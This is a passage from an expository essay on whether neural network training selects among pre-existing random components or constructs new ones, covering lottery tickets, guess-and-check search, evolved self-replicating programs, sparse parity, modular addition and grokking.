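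Deletion alone can turn a random network into a copy of a small target network. A bundle of random paths replaces each connection in the target, and deletion leaves only the paths whose strengths add up to that connection's weight. Each path runs through an extra neuron, so its strength is the product of two random weights. These extra neurons are why one version of the theorem starts from a random network twice as deep as the target.

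The bundles must be wide enough, and researchers quickly lowered the width they could prove sufficient. According to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Malach and colleagues gave the first proof in 2020. It required a random network polynomially larger than the target, much larger than experiments seemed to require. The same year, Pensia and colleagues and Orseau and colleagues reduced the excess to a logarithmic factor. With such a factor, increasing the target from a thousand neurons to a million only about doubles the number of random neurons needed per target neuron.

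Later proofs extended the result to convolutional networks, which process images, and to several related designs. The survey's transformer studies mostly concern subnetworks whose weights were trained at some stage, so we can learn little from them about what a purely random transformer contains.

The theorem is weaker support for the selection account than it looks, because it covers every small target network equally, including the useless ones. The random weights contain no information about the task, so all of it enters through the yes-or-no choice of whether to keep each connection. In the same way, anyone can get a given sentence out of a long enough string of random letters by crossing out the rest, but they have to know which letters to keep.

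Single weights are also easier to combine than the components that matter in a language model, such as neurons and attention heads, because each of those contains many numbers that have to be right together. Becchetti and colleagues studied random parts that each consist of d numbers, where a subset has to hit d targets at once. They proved that the number of parts required grows at most with the cube of d, apart from logarithmic factors. A simple count of subsets shows that it grows at least in proportion to d. Selection among ready-made components therefore needs more candidates when each component is more complicated.

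### Why they are hard to find

Christopherson and colleagues attribute much of edge-popup's difficulty to the fact that the user must fix in advance what fraction of connections each layer keeps, and there is no good rule for choosing those fractions. A network with 950 weights in three layers has over 18 million possible combinations of fractions.

This method gives every connection a second score with no weight behind it, then selects the top half of all the scores in each layer. The more of these empty scores it selects, the fewer real connections the layer keeps, so the fraction kept in each layer is set during the search. The method found subnetworks with 82.7% accuracy after removing 81% of the connections, and 78.0% after removing 90%, which is nearly the same as edge-popup's 77.7% at that sparsity. It seems to help more by sparing the user a search over settings than by improving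 the subnetworks. Its theorem guarantees only that the method can represent every subnetwork, not that gradient descent on the scores will reach a good one.

Altmann and colleagues searched without gradients. Their genetic algorithm starts with a population of subnetworks of the same random network. In each generation it crosses some of them, switches single connections on or off in others, and adds a few new random subnetworks. It then keeps the 100 most accurate, breaking ties in favor of the smaller subnetwork. On easy two-way classification tasks, using at most a few thousand connections, the evolved subnetworks were smaller and more accurate than those edge-popup found. One of these tasks is separating two crescent-shaped clouds of points, which an ordinary trained network with six hidden neurons can do almost perfectly.

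Blind search can therefore find strong lottery tickets, but so far it has done so only in small networks. The largest network in that study had 7,400 connections, which gives more than 10²²⁰⁰ possible subnetworks. Altmann and colleagues report that their genetic operations were insufficient in some of the settings they tried.

### Guess and check

A simpler procedure, guess and check, selects among whole networks instead of choosing parts. The experimenter draws all of a network's weights at random, repeats this until a network labels every training example correctly, and then measures how that network performs on new examples.

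Researchers took up this wasteful procedure because of a puzzle about ordinary training. Large networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, so they can fit it in countless ways, many of which give nonsense on new data. Yet gradient descent tends to end at settings that generalise. One explanation is that gradient descent itself is biased towards such settings. The rival explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that settings that generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data, so almost any search would land on one. Under the volume hypothesis, generalisation results from selection, with the training data as the criterion.

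Selecting random networks that fit the training data could also find networks that get new cases right. Suppose that one random network in 2²⁰, about a million, computes the right rule, which corresponds to 20 bits of functional information, and that every other network is wrong on at least 10% of cases. A wrong network then passes m training examples with probability at most $0.9^m$. At 132 examples, at most about one wrong network passes for every right one. At 200, fewer than one wrong network passes per thousand right ones, so nearly every network that fits the data computes the right rule. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the bits of functional information, while the number of guesses needed doubles with every bit. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a formal result of this kind, in which bad networks make up only a small share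 of those that fit the data.

The calculation holds only if the right rule is reasonably common among random networks. There is some reason to expect this when the rule is simple, because many settings of the weights compute the same function, and far more settings compute a simple function than a complicated one.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues compared gradient descent with guess and check and other gradient-free methods. With very few training examples, the only setting where guessing is computationally feasible, the methods had comparable accuracy on new data. The researchers concluded that generalisation does not depend strongly on the search method.

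Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and disagreed. They trained on 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens, and used each method to collect 2,000 small networks that classified all 16 correctly. With the starting weights that Chiang's team had used, gradient descent reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8%. But those starting weights were unusually large. Large weights make a network's outputs extreme, so its loss is almost zero as soon as it gets the training images right, and gradient descent practically stops there. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because rescaling the weights of such a network leaves its answers the same.

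Peleg and Hein then took networks found by guess and check, which already fit the data perfectly, and trained them with gradient descent. Their accuracy on new images went up in almost all cases. Gradient descent must therefore do something besides finding a network that fits the data.

These experiments are small because the number of guesses needed doubles with each added example. Guessing at random between two labels gets all 16 examples right once in 65,536 tries on average, and all 32 right once in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images.

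Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, went up to 600 images in ten categories by counting networks instead of drawing them. All weights in their networks were either +1 or −1, and the networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 of them. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, walks through the space of networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It becomes less and less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often, and from these adjustments it works out how many networks have each combination. The most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images is then what guess and check would typically give. For the basic network, the results were:

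| Training images | Digits, random sampling | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random sampling | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent's lead shrank from 30 points to 13.5 on the digits and from 27 points to 9 on the clothing. But for a deeper network on the digits, the lead grew from 8 points with 300 images to almost 13 with 600. Pakman and colleagues think the shrinking lead reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used more data and a different method of counting. In many of Yang's models, typical random networks that fit the data did as well as carefully trained ones.

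This reading seems reasonable, but the table also allows a less favorable one. Even at 600 images, random sampling lost every comparison, and nobody can extend the count to the data sets people use to train useful models. Networks with only two possible values per weight may also behave differently from ordinary ones, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge.

Guess and check is the strictest form of the Bayesian update. It starts from the distribution of random networks and throws out every network that contradicts the data. In 2021 Mingard and colleagues argued that ordinary training approximates this update, so gradient descent arrives at a given function about as often as guess and check would. Peleg and Hein object that the argument assumes infinitely wide networks.

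Width matters for the selection account because, in the pair model, a larger supply of components makes a useful combination more likely. Peleg and Hein found that greater width helped gradient descent but not guess and check. Wider random networks were no more likely to fit the training data, and their accuracy on new images hardly changed. Pakman and colleagues did find an advantage for the wider of two networks under random sampling, but it was at most 2.4 points, and it was absent in one of six comparisons. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model made of products of weight matrices, guess and check generalises worse as width grows.

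A likely reason is that guess and check can't remove parts of a network. A wider random network contains more good combinations but also more useless parts, and all of them contribute to the output. Edge-popup can delete the useless ones. The supply of components in the pair model therefore helps only if selection can act on individual components.

### A soup of random programs

In the experiments so far, researchers chose a task and selected for it. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues at Google studied an ability that no test rewarded. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), they filled a simulated world with 524,288 random 32-byte programs. The programs ran on an emulated Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. They were spread across 32 separate grids, each with its own arithmetic task, such as computing 2n or n³ + n² + n from an input n.

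The simulation runs for a million rounds. In each round:

1. Every program has a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes changes to a random value.
2. The simulator pairs programs, usually with a neighbour. With probability 5%, the partner can come from anywhere in the world.
3. It runs the first program of each pair alone on three inputs. If all three answers are right, the pair interacts with a probability close to 1, slightly lower for slow programs. If not, the probability is 0.3.
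4. For an interaction, it joins the two programs into one 64-byte memory, executes up to 512 instructions from the first byte onwards, and cuts the memory in half again. The halves replace the two programs.

A program spreads only if its own instructions happen to write its bytes over its partner's, because the procedure has no separate copying step. A correct answer only makes a program more likely to run next to another one.

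Programs that copied themselves appeared reliably and took over the grids. The earliest kind was a long chain of instruction pairs, each with a load instruction that picks up two bytes and a push instruction that writes them into the partner's half. A chain that copies the whole program fills all 32 bytes, which leaves no room for arithmetic. The number of solved tasks fell while these replicators spread. Later they were replaced by a kind that needs only a few bytes because it uses a single processor instruction to copy a whole block of memory. The number of solved tasks rose once this kind had taken over.

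The tasks also affected how the programs copied themselves. Without tasks, the compact replicators still won because they survive mutations better, but they took longer. When the team disabled the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, programs with a hand-built copying loop took over. This happened consistently only when there were tasks, and without them the change was incomplete after ten million rounds.

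In a few runs, programs came to behave differently in tests than in interactions, although nobody had specified this. The simulator puts the test input in one of the processor's registers, which is almost never zero during a test and always zero during an interaction. Some programs came to branch on this register. They stopped early in a test, where the step penalty reduces a program's chance of interacting if it runs extra instructions, and kept running in an interaction, where they needed the time to copy themselves.

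The experimenters did not write a replicator, but they gave the programs a processor with an instruction for copying blocks of memory. They also put each program's bytes right next to its partner's, let it overwrite the partner's bytes, and started most registers at convenient values. In this environment, a replicator can be as short as four bytes. One random program in 2³², about 4 billion, starts with those four bytes, so this replicator has 32 bits of functional information. Replication in general has fewer because other byte sequences also work. About 8,000 programs mutate in each round, or 8 billion over the whole run, so replication was roughly within reach of the search even without partial progress.

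Selection also favours programs that copy themselves, because a program that does not is eventually overwritten by one that does, whatever the tasks are. So the tests did not reward replication, but the selection criterion did, if "selection criterion" means whatever determines which variants last. The corresponding question for an unspecified capability in a language model is whether the loss rewards it in a way nobody noticed.

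Cumulative selection needs partial solutions that are rewarded, and here the simpler tasks supplied them for the harder ones. With no contact between grids, the programs solved only linear tasks. The team also gave each task its own population of all 524,288 programs, and these populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, although each was 32 times larger than a single grid. Rewarding answers by how close they came to the right number did not help. This makes sense because a program that outputs 48 instead of 49 need not be any closer, in its bytes, to one that can square 7. Programs did much better when they could take over working code for an easier polynomial from another grid.

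Copying themselves did not help programs solve the tasks. In a control experiment, the simulator copied programs perfectly, which left all 32 bytes free for arithmetic. These programs solved quadratic tasks in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with 50–60% for programs that had to copy themselves. They solved cubic tasks in 21–31% of runs, compared with 4–7%.

### Random reservoirs and rule arrays

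Reservoir computing keeps a random network fixed and trains only the part that reads it. Frank (2024), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, compares the network to a pond into which someone drops stones. The pattern of waves at any moment holds information about the earlier stones. In the network, each node's value depends on its own previous value, on the other nodes and on the new input:

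$$x_{t+\Delta t} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha \tanh(W x_t + W_{in} u_{t+\Delta t})$$

Here x lists the values of the nodes, u is the input, α sets how fast the nodes change, and the connection strengths W and W_in are random and never change. A regression then finds the combination of node values that best predicts what the input will be a little later. In Frank's example, 20 randomly connected nodes were enough to predict a complicated fluctuating signal two time units ahead.

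Frank, an evolutionary biologist, uses this to address an old puzzle about how perception evolves, since sensing something is useless without a response, and a response is impossible without sensing. If a cell's random chemistry already records something about its surroundings, selection only has to find a way to use the record. Random networks can thus supply general-purpose material before any selection for a purpose. But the readout is fitted to the answer, and that fitting accounts for much of the result.

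Selecting reservoirs for one property can also improve another. Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2026) evolved reservoirs whose wiring came from scans of human brains (*Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*). When they selected for accurate forecasts, a measure of emergence also rose. The measure compares how much information a forecast carries about its own next value with how much the individual neurons carry. Selecting for this measure made forecasts more accurate, apart from brief setbacks. However, regression had already fitted every readout to forecast the signal, so even then the process included some optimization for accuracy.

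In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, uses an even simpler system called a "rule array". This is a grid of black and white cells in which each position uses one of two simple rules to compute its colour from the cells before it. The learning procedure repeatedly flips the rule at one random position and keeps the change unless the result gets worse. In one run, it took 1,705 flips, 780 of which went into the final array, to produce a pattern that died out after exactly 30 steps. After 50,000 flips, another array came close to computing a simple numerical function.

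Always making the single best flip worked much worse. On the numerical function, the arrays got stuck almost at once from nearly every starting point. The random procedure avoids this partly because it accepts changes that make no difference, so it can drift until a helpful flip becomes available. Wolfram notes that a map of the best single flips does not show flips that help only in combination.

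Wolfram concludes from these models that machine learning samples from the complicated behaviour that simple rules produce and keeps whatever happens to fit, rather than building structured mechanisms. This is the boldest statement of the selection account in any of this work. It fits the rule arrays, whose solutions don't look like anything a person would design. But it goes too far as a general claim about machine learning, because researchers have found parts with identifiable jobs in trained networks, such as induction heads and the separate neurons Llama uses for units and tens in addition.

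### The cost of search in a large model

The experiments make it plausible that useful random combinations exist, but the computation needed to find them is a larger obstacle. Pakman and colleagues' counting runs took up to 645 hours for networks with 152,000 two-valued weights and 600 images. GPT-3 has over a million times as many weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Guess and check would also have no perfect score to stop at, because the next word of a text is rarely certain.

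Wolfram estimates that testing every possible flip in an n-by-n rule array takes about n⁴ operations, because each of the n² flips requires a fresh run of the whole array. Gradient descent avoids most of this computation. In a network with continuous weights, backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, reuses intermediate results to find the slope for every weight in one pass. With this guidance, gradient descent can find solutions that blind selection would never find.

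Ordinary training adjusts all of a network's weights, whereas edge-popup keeps them frozen and only selects among them. A circuit in a trained language model may therefore have had no working counterpart in the network before training, even if some other subnetwork of the same random weights could have performed the same task.

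## Does gradient training select among random parts or build new ones?

Gradient descent looks different from selection. Selection keeps some variants unchanged and drops others, while gradient descent changes every weight at every step, in a direction computed from the data. For this reason, a commenter on *Optimisation*, an online essay that lists gradient descent among its examples of selection, objected that training has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another commenter replied that gradient descent selects among all the small steps it could take next. That reply defines selection so broadly that any process that goes one way instead of another would count.

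Comparing growth rates is more useful. Under the replicator equation, a type grows in proportion to its share and its fitness, and an absent type stays absent. Now take the "mat" and "moon" network, whose score is the product of a and b. If g is the amount by which the loss falls per unit of extra score, gradient descent changes a at the rate gb and b at the rate ga. The score therefore changes at the rate

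$$\frac{d(ab)}{dt} = g\,(a^2 + b^2).$$

When the two weights are equal, the right-hand side is 2g times the score, so the score grows in proportion to its current size and its usefulness, as a type does under selection. When a = 1 and b = 0, the score is zero but still grows at the rate g. Gradient descent thus amplifies existing combinations, as selection does, but it can also start a two-part combination as long as at least one part is present.

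If training mostly selects among random parts, the initial random draw should determine which parts end up in the finished network. Networks with more random parts should succeed more often, and a few runs should finish very early by chance. Researchers have tested all three predictions in small networks.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

The best-known evidence for selection comes from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They proposed that a large random network contains a much smaller subnetwork, which they call a winning ticket, that can match the whole network's accuracy in at most as many training steps if it trains alone from its original starting weights. A winning ticket still has to learn the task, unlike a strong lottery ticket, which works untrained.

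They find winning tickets as follows:

1. Draw random weights for the full network and save a copy.
2. Train the network in the usual way.
3. Prune it, which means deleting the connections whose weights ended up smallest.
4. Rewind the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Retrain the smaller network, leaving the deleted connections out.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 produces smaller tickets. Removing 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves 21% of the original weights (0.8⁷) after seven rounds.

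The first test used a network with 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. Pruned to 21% of its weights, it reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. At 13.5%, it was also about 0.3 percentage points more accurate. It fell back to the full network's performance only at 3.6%. Convolutional networks that classify small photographs gained more, learning up to 3.5 times as fast.

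Frankle and Carbin then kept each ticket's connections but drew new random weights for them. The redrawn digit network lost accuracy once pruned to about 21% of its weights, whereas the original tickets kept their accuracy down to 2.9%. At 21%, the original ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the redrawn version and was half a percentage point more accurate. The starting values therefore matter as well as the pattern of connections. In two of the convolutional networks, though, moderate pruning did not reduce accuracy even with new weights, so the pattern contributed to the tickets' performance there.

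They then conjectured that ordinary training of the full network also finds a well-initialised subset of weights and trains it. This would be a nearly pure selection account, and they labelled it untested. Their experiments do not establish it, because step 3 chooses connections using the final weights of a fully trained network, so the choice already contains information from the whole data set. The procedure shows that a good subnetwork was available at the start, but training the full network might still have worked in some other way.

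Later work also suggests a smaller role for the random draw. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) reports that rewinding to a point early in training gives more stable tickets than rewinding to the very start, especially in deeper networks, so the useful starting values in those networks are partly a product of gradient descent. Good subnetworks may also not be rare once a network has trained for a long time. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in pretrained language models, a large enough random subset of the weights is sufficient for further training by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

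### What a winning ticket preserves

Pruning experiments normally can't show what a ticket contains, because the weights can't be interpreted. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) uses a task in which they can be. Its networks learn formulas that are true when all four inputs in at least one group are on. A neuron can detect a group by having positive weights on all four of the group's inputs. Neurons that count as evidence against the formula develop one positive weight and three negative ones. Because each pattern consists of four signs, it is easy to count how many were already right in the random network.

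In the full network, 59% of the places that ended up with a finished pattern had started with at most one of the four signs wrong, compared with 39% of all places. This head start was modest. The places that ended up with a pattern had started with 1.3 wrong signs on average, and 41% of them had started with two or more.

Some places with a promising start still lost their pattern during training, most often on neurons that were already close to patterns for several other groups. A neuron that responds to too many groups mixes them up, so the patterns that last have to fit together on the available neurons. When Bebchuk and Shavit retrained a ticket, it often developed the same pattern on a different neuron. They conclude that a ticket preserves a family of compatible starting points rather than particular finished parts.

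To see how much the choice of connections was worth, they compared several networks with 256 weights in the first layer:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all connections | 70.7% |
| 32 neurons, random half of the connections | 73.6% |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to the start | 76.7% |
| 32 neurons, all connections (512 weights) | 77.1% |

About half of the ticket's advantage over the small network came from spreading the same number of weights over more neurons, and the rest came from information about which connections to keep.

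Pruning also changes what the remaining weights do. Inputs in this model reach the neurons in scrambled form, so each weight affects a neuron's response to many inputs, and deleting one weight changes all of those responses. In one run, applying the final pruning pattern to the random starting weights gave 85.6% accuracy before retraining. The deletions had created patterns that the full random network did not have. Retraining raised accuracy to 96.3%, compared with 97.8% for the full network. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas.

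### Thirty switches and no partial credit

In the formula task, a neuron with three of the four signs right is already somewhat useful. The sparse parity task offers no such partial benefit. Each example is a random setting of n switches, k of which control a light, and flipping any one of those k turns the light on or off. The learner sees the settings and whether the light is on, and must work out which switches control it.

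With 30 switches and three that matter, there are 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060 possible triples. Every wrong triple predicts the light correctly exactly half the time, even if two of its three switches are right, so a learner that guesses and checks gets no sign of whether a guess is close. The search is the hard part. It needs little data, since each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, and after 20 examples the expected number left is 0.004.

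A blind searcher that guesses triples at random needs 4,060 tries on average. If it does not know how many switches matter, it faces 2³⁰ subsets, about a billion. Its finishing times would also have a recognisable distribution, with the first try the most likely finishing time, because every guess has the same chance of being right. Out of a million searchers for triples, about 246 would succeed on that try.

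In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many types of network on this task with a constant supply of new examples. They used 10 to 30 switches, of which two to four mattered. Even a single neuron with a suitable response function could learn the task. Successful runs took at most 100,000 steps. The number of steps depended on how many switches mattered, although nothing built into the networks favoured a small set. For most of a typical run the error stayed close to 50%, then fell abruptly.

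Three results count against a blind search, though one would look like that from the outside. Across a million runs, none finished much earlier than the typical time. Runs with the same starting weights but different training examples finished at similar times, so the random start largely set the time. A blind search should also finish ten times sooner with ten times as many neurons, but the benefit of extra neurons soon levelled off.

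### How the slope reveals the hidden switches

A small example shows where the signal comes from. Five switches are each set to +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of two of them, though which two is hidden. One neuron takes all five switches as input, with every weight equal to 1. It is active when more switches are at +1 than at −1, and it then outputs their sum. The loss is the negative of the output times the right answer.

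The slope for each weight depends on the average, over all 32 settings, of the answer times that weight's switch, with settings where the neuron is inactive counted as zero. For a hidden switch, this product equals the other hidden switch, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. For an irrelevant switch, it is a product of three different switches. The average is 0.1875 for a hidden switch and −0.0625 for an irrelevant one. After one step of size 1, the two hidden weights have risen to 1.19 and the other three have fallen to 0.94.

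This neuron cannot compute the answer, but its slope is already different for the switches that matter. The difference shrinks as the number of switches grows, so training needs roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples to distinguish it from noise. Barak and colleagues proved that networks can learn the task this way when k is even. The method takes a lot of computation, close to a known lower limit for learning from noisy averages of this kind. All five weights in the example started out identical, so gradient descent found the right switches without a lucky component to select.

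The flat stretch before the sudden success has a similar explanation. The team analysed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own share of the switches. Suppose there are 30 switches in three groups of ten, with one hidden switch in each group and all weights starting at 1. On average, the 27 irrelevant weights do not move. Each hidden weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two hidden weights. Since all three stay equal, that rate is w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t) at time t. The accuracy follows from counting how often a hidden switch outweighs the other nine in its group:

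| Time | Hidden weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 56% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 78% |
| 0.82 | 5.6 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% |

The hidden weights grow throughout the run, but accuracy stays flat for the first two-thirds of it. With more switches, accuracy starts nearer to 50% and stays flat for almost the whole run. Barak and colleagues found such hidden progress in real networks too, where the largest change in any weight since the start rose steadily while the loss stayed flat.

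A capability can therefore appear abruptly without any rare combination arising by chance. This explanation of abrupt emergence rivals the selection account's, and a loss curve alone is not enough to distinguish them.

### More neurons as more chances

Barak and colleagues gave their networks as many examples as they needed. With a fixed, small set of examples, luck plays a larger part. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved a limit on what gradient training can do for the hardest choice of hidden switches. With r weights, T training steps and m examples, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the chance of success is at most about

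$$\frac{2\,r\,T\,m}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where the denominator is the number of possible subsets. With 100 switches and six that matter, that number is about 1.2 billion. A shortage of examples can be made good by more weights, more steps or a lucky run.

Extra neurons help because some start in a better position than others. Suppose each neuron starts out connected to 10 of the 30 switches, chosen at random. The chance that all three hidden switches are among its ten is (10 × 9 × 8)/(30 × 29 × 28), or 3%. Such a neuron has fewer irrelevant switches to rule out, so by the rule for the slope, ignoring constants, it needs about 10² = 100 examples instead of 30² = 900. The chance that a network contains at least one such neuron is 26% with 10 neurons and 95% with 100.

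The lucky neuron's random connections narrow the 4,060 possible triples to the 120 within its ten switches, but gradient descent still has to find the right one among them. In terms of functional information, picking out one triple in 4,060 takes 12 bits, of which the random draw supplies 5 and the gradient supplies 7.

Edelman and colleagues tested this with about 200,000 training runs, using networks of 10 to 100,000 neurons and data sets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and steps. Starting each neuron with only a few connections, ideally two, also helped. In some ranges, more data made success rarer. On 16 classification tasks with real tables of data, wide networks also tended to do better when examples were scarce, though the team calls these results preliminary.

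The two parity studies seem to disagree about width because they describe different conditions. With unlimited data, almost any neuron eventually gets a clear enough slope, so adding neurons helps little. With scarce data, only lucky neurons get one, and a wider network is more likely to have some. Gradient descent can also strengthen a lucky neuron until it dominates the output, which may be why width helped gradient descent but not guess and check in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

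### Frequencies that compete

Modular addition can show how training chooses between several workable solutions, which parity cannot because it has one right answer. The task is to add two numbers on a clock face with p hours, so with p = 59, 40 + 30 gives 11. Networks often learn to place the numbers on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. The circle of frequency k puts the number t at the angle 2πkt/p, and for p = 59, 29 different circles work.

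In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) followed these circles through training. Each number starts as a random list of 128 values, which contains a little of every circle. After training, only three to five circles remained strong and the rest had shrunk to almost nothing. The network needs several because one circle could not solve the task and two left a high loss, while three brought the loss close to zero.

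The circles that started out strongest were the most likely to survive. For each of 10 random sets of starting lists, the team trained 50 networks that differed in their other weights and their data. The correlation between a circle's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. Circles that grew fastest, or shrank least, in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier using both measures predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy, but if three to five of 29 circles survive, a rule that always predicts failure is right 83% to 90% of the time.

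Intervention gives stronger evidence. When Ding and colleagues enlarged one circle in the starting lists well above the others, it survived almost every time. When they shrank it, it rarely did. The selection account predicts this result, which shows that starting strength causes survival and isn't just correlated with it. In another test, they gave two circles a large starting strength and set all others close to zero. The strongest always survived, but the network sometimes revived one of the near-zero circles instead of using the runner-up. That would be hard to explain if training only kept or dropped ready-made circles.

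He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why small head starts are so decisive. They trained networks of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Any list of 23 values is the sum of a constant and waves of 11 frequencies, and each neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all of them. After training, each neuron's weights formed almost a pure wave of a single frequency. For small starting weights, they proved that which frequency wins depends on how strong it was at the start and how well its wave in the neuron's input weights lined up with its wave in the output weights.

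Each frequency's growth depends on its strength in both layers, so its growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its strength, as with the hidden weights in the parity example. Suppose two frequencies start with strengths of 0.10 and 0.08 and equally good alignment. By the time the first has grown a hundredfold, to 10, the second has reached only 0.38, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.25 to 26.

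Training here also goes beyond selection by rotating the waves in the two layers until they line up, so a frequency that started out badly aligned can still win if it is strong enough. Each neuron's own random start settles its frequency, but no single neuron gives reliable answers. He et al. show that each neuron's output contains errors that depend on the position of its wave, and that these errors cancel when many neurons with different positions add up their outputs.

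### Memorising and generalising circuits

Networks that learn modular addition from only some of the possible sums often get every training example right early on but fail on new ones. After thousands more steps with almost no training error, they start to get the new ones right as well. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes grokking as competition between a circuit that memorises the training examples, which forms quickly, and one that computes the sum, which forms slowly. Training usually combines the loss on the training examples with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. The paper calls a circuit more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, because weight decay then penalises it less. Once both circuits exist, training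 can lower the combined loss and weight penalty by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the number of training examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a memorising circuit needs 0.02 units of weight per example, while a circuit that computes sums needs 30 units however many examples there are. The memorising circuit then needs less weight than the other below 1,500 examples and more above that.

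From this, Varma and colleagues made a prediction nobody had tested, that a network that has learned to generalise should go back to memorising if it continues to train on a small enough part of the same data. In small transformers trained on sums modulo 113, accuracy on new sums fell from 100% to nearly zero when the number of examples was below a threshold. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay, as expected from the theory. Close to the threshold, where the two circuits should be about equally efficient, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with only middling accuracy on new sums.

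Weight decay plays a similar role in other experiments. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found that when networks grok sparse parity, a few neurons grow quickly and come to dominate the predictions while the rest slowly shrink. In the modular addition networks of He and colleagues, each neuron has several frequencies after the memorising phase, and weight decay then removes all but the strongest. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, varied the strength of weight decay in networks trained on sums modulo 97. At a strength of 1.0, the networks generalised after about 8,900 steps. At 0.1 they took about 147,000 steps, and without weight decay, none of the three networks had generalised after 50,000 steps.

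Weight decay is the part of ordinary training that most resembles culling, because it shrinks weights that do not reduce the training loss enough to offset the decay. But other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, usually more slowly, so Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits. The competing circuits were not both present at the start. Earlier work that the team cites shows that the circuit for sums keeps developing long after the training error has reached zero, so training was selecting between the two circuits while still building one of them.

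### A feature lottery in a language model

These tasks are tiny, but Yang also looked for something similar in data from a real language model. Yang used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Interpretability researchers use these features because many of them have a recognisable meaning. This autoencoder had a dictionary of 2,048 features and was trained for 20,000 steps on activity from the middle of Pythia-160M, a small open language model.

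Yang scored each feature by its purity, which is the share of the 100 tokens that activate it most that belong to the most common part of speech among them. A feature that responds only to verbs scores 1, while a feature that responds to tokens at random scores about 0.22, because about 22 of every 100 random tokens are nouns. Yang ranked the features after 1,000 steps, or 5% of training. By the end of training, the top tenth had reached a purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth had reached 0.47.

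The comparison with 0.22 makes the early ranking look better than it is. In one run, unranked features averaged a final purity of 0.58, so choosing the early leaders added about 0.24. Across all features, the rank correlation between purity at 5% of training and final purity was 0.41, so most of the final order was still undecided at that point. The result did hold across three random seeds, a second type of autoencoder, and dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features.

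Yang calls the comparison with lottery tickets a weak analogy because Frankle and Carbin traced winning tickets back to the initial weights, whereas the feature ranking only becomes informative after training is under way. Yang also notes that the tickets could train alone, while the features need to keep training together. The measurements support the first reason. Purity at step 46 had a correlation of only 0.03 with final purity. The correlation was 0.16 at step 261, around the time the features began to separate, and 0.88 at step 10,000. If the random start did fix the winners, this measure could not detect it.

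The study also provides little evidence about how the language model learned. Pythia's weights did not change during the experiment, so the autoencoder formed its features from activity that was already organised. Purity is based only on parts of speech, so a feature for place names or dates could be just as meaningful without scoring well.

### How much of this is selection?

The circles in modular addition only just meet Ellerman's condition that the variants exist before selection acts. Any list of numbers can be broken down into frequencies, and a random list contains all of them. But the frequencies differ in strength, they compete for limited room, and enlarging one at the start makes it win. That is enough to call the outcome selection, even though training also reshapes the winners. In the neuron with five equal weights, by contrast, the weights don't vary, so there is nothing to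 select among, and the information about which switches matter comes only from the gradient.

Most of the experiments lie between these two, and the lucky parity neuron illustrates one way to measure where. Finding the right triple took 12 bits, of which 5 came from the random draw and 7 from the gradient. Blind selection would have to get all 12 from random draws. For a circuit in a large language model, nobody knows the total or the split, but the question becomes how much came from selection and how much from construction.

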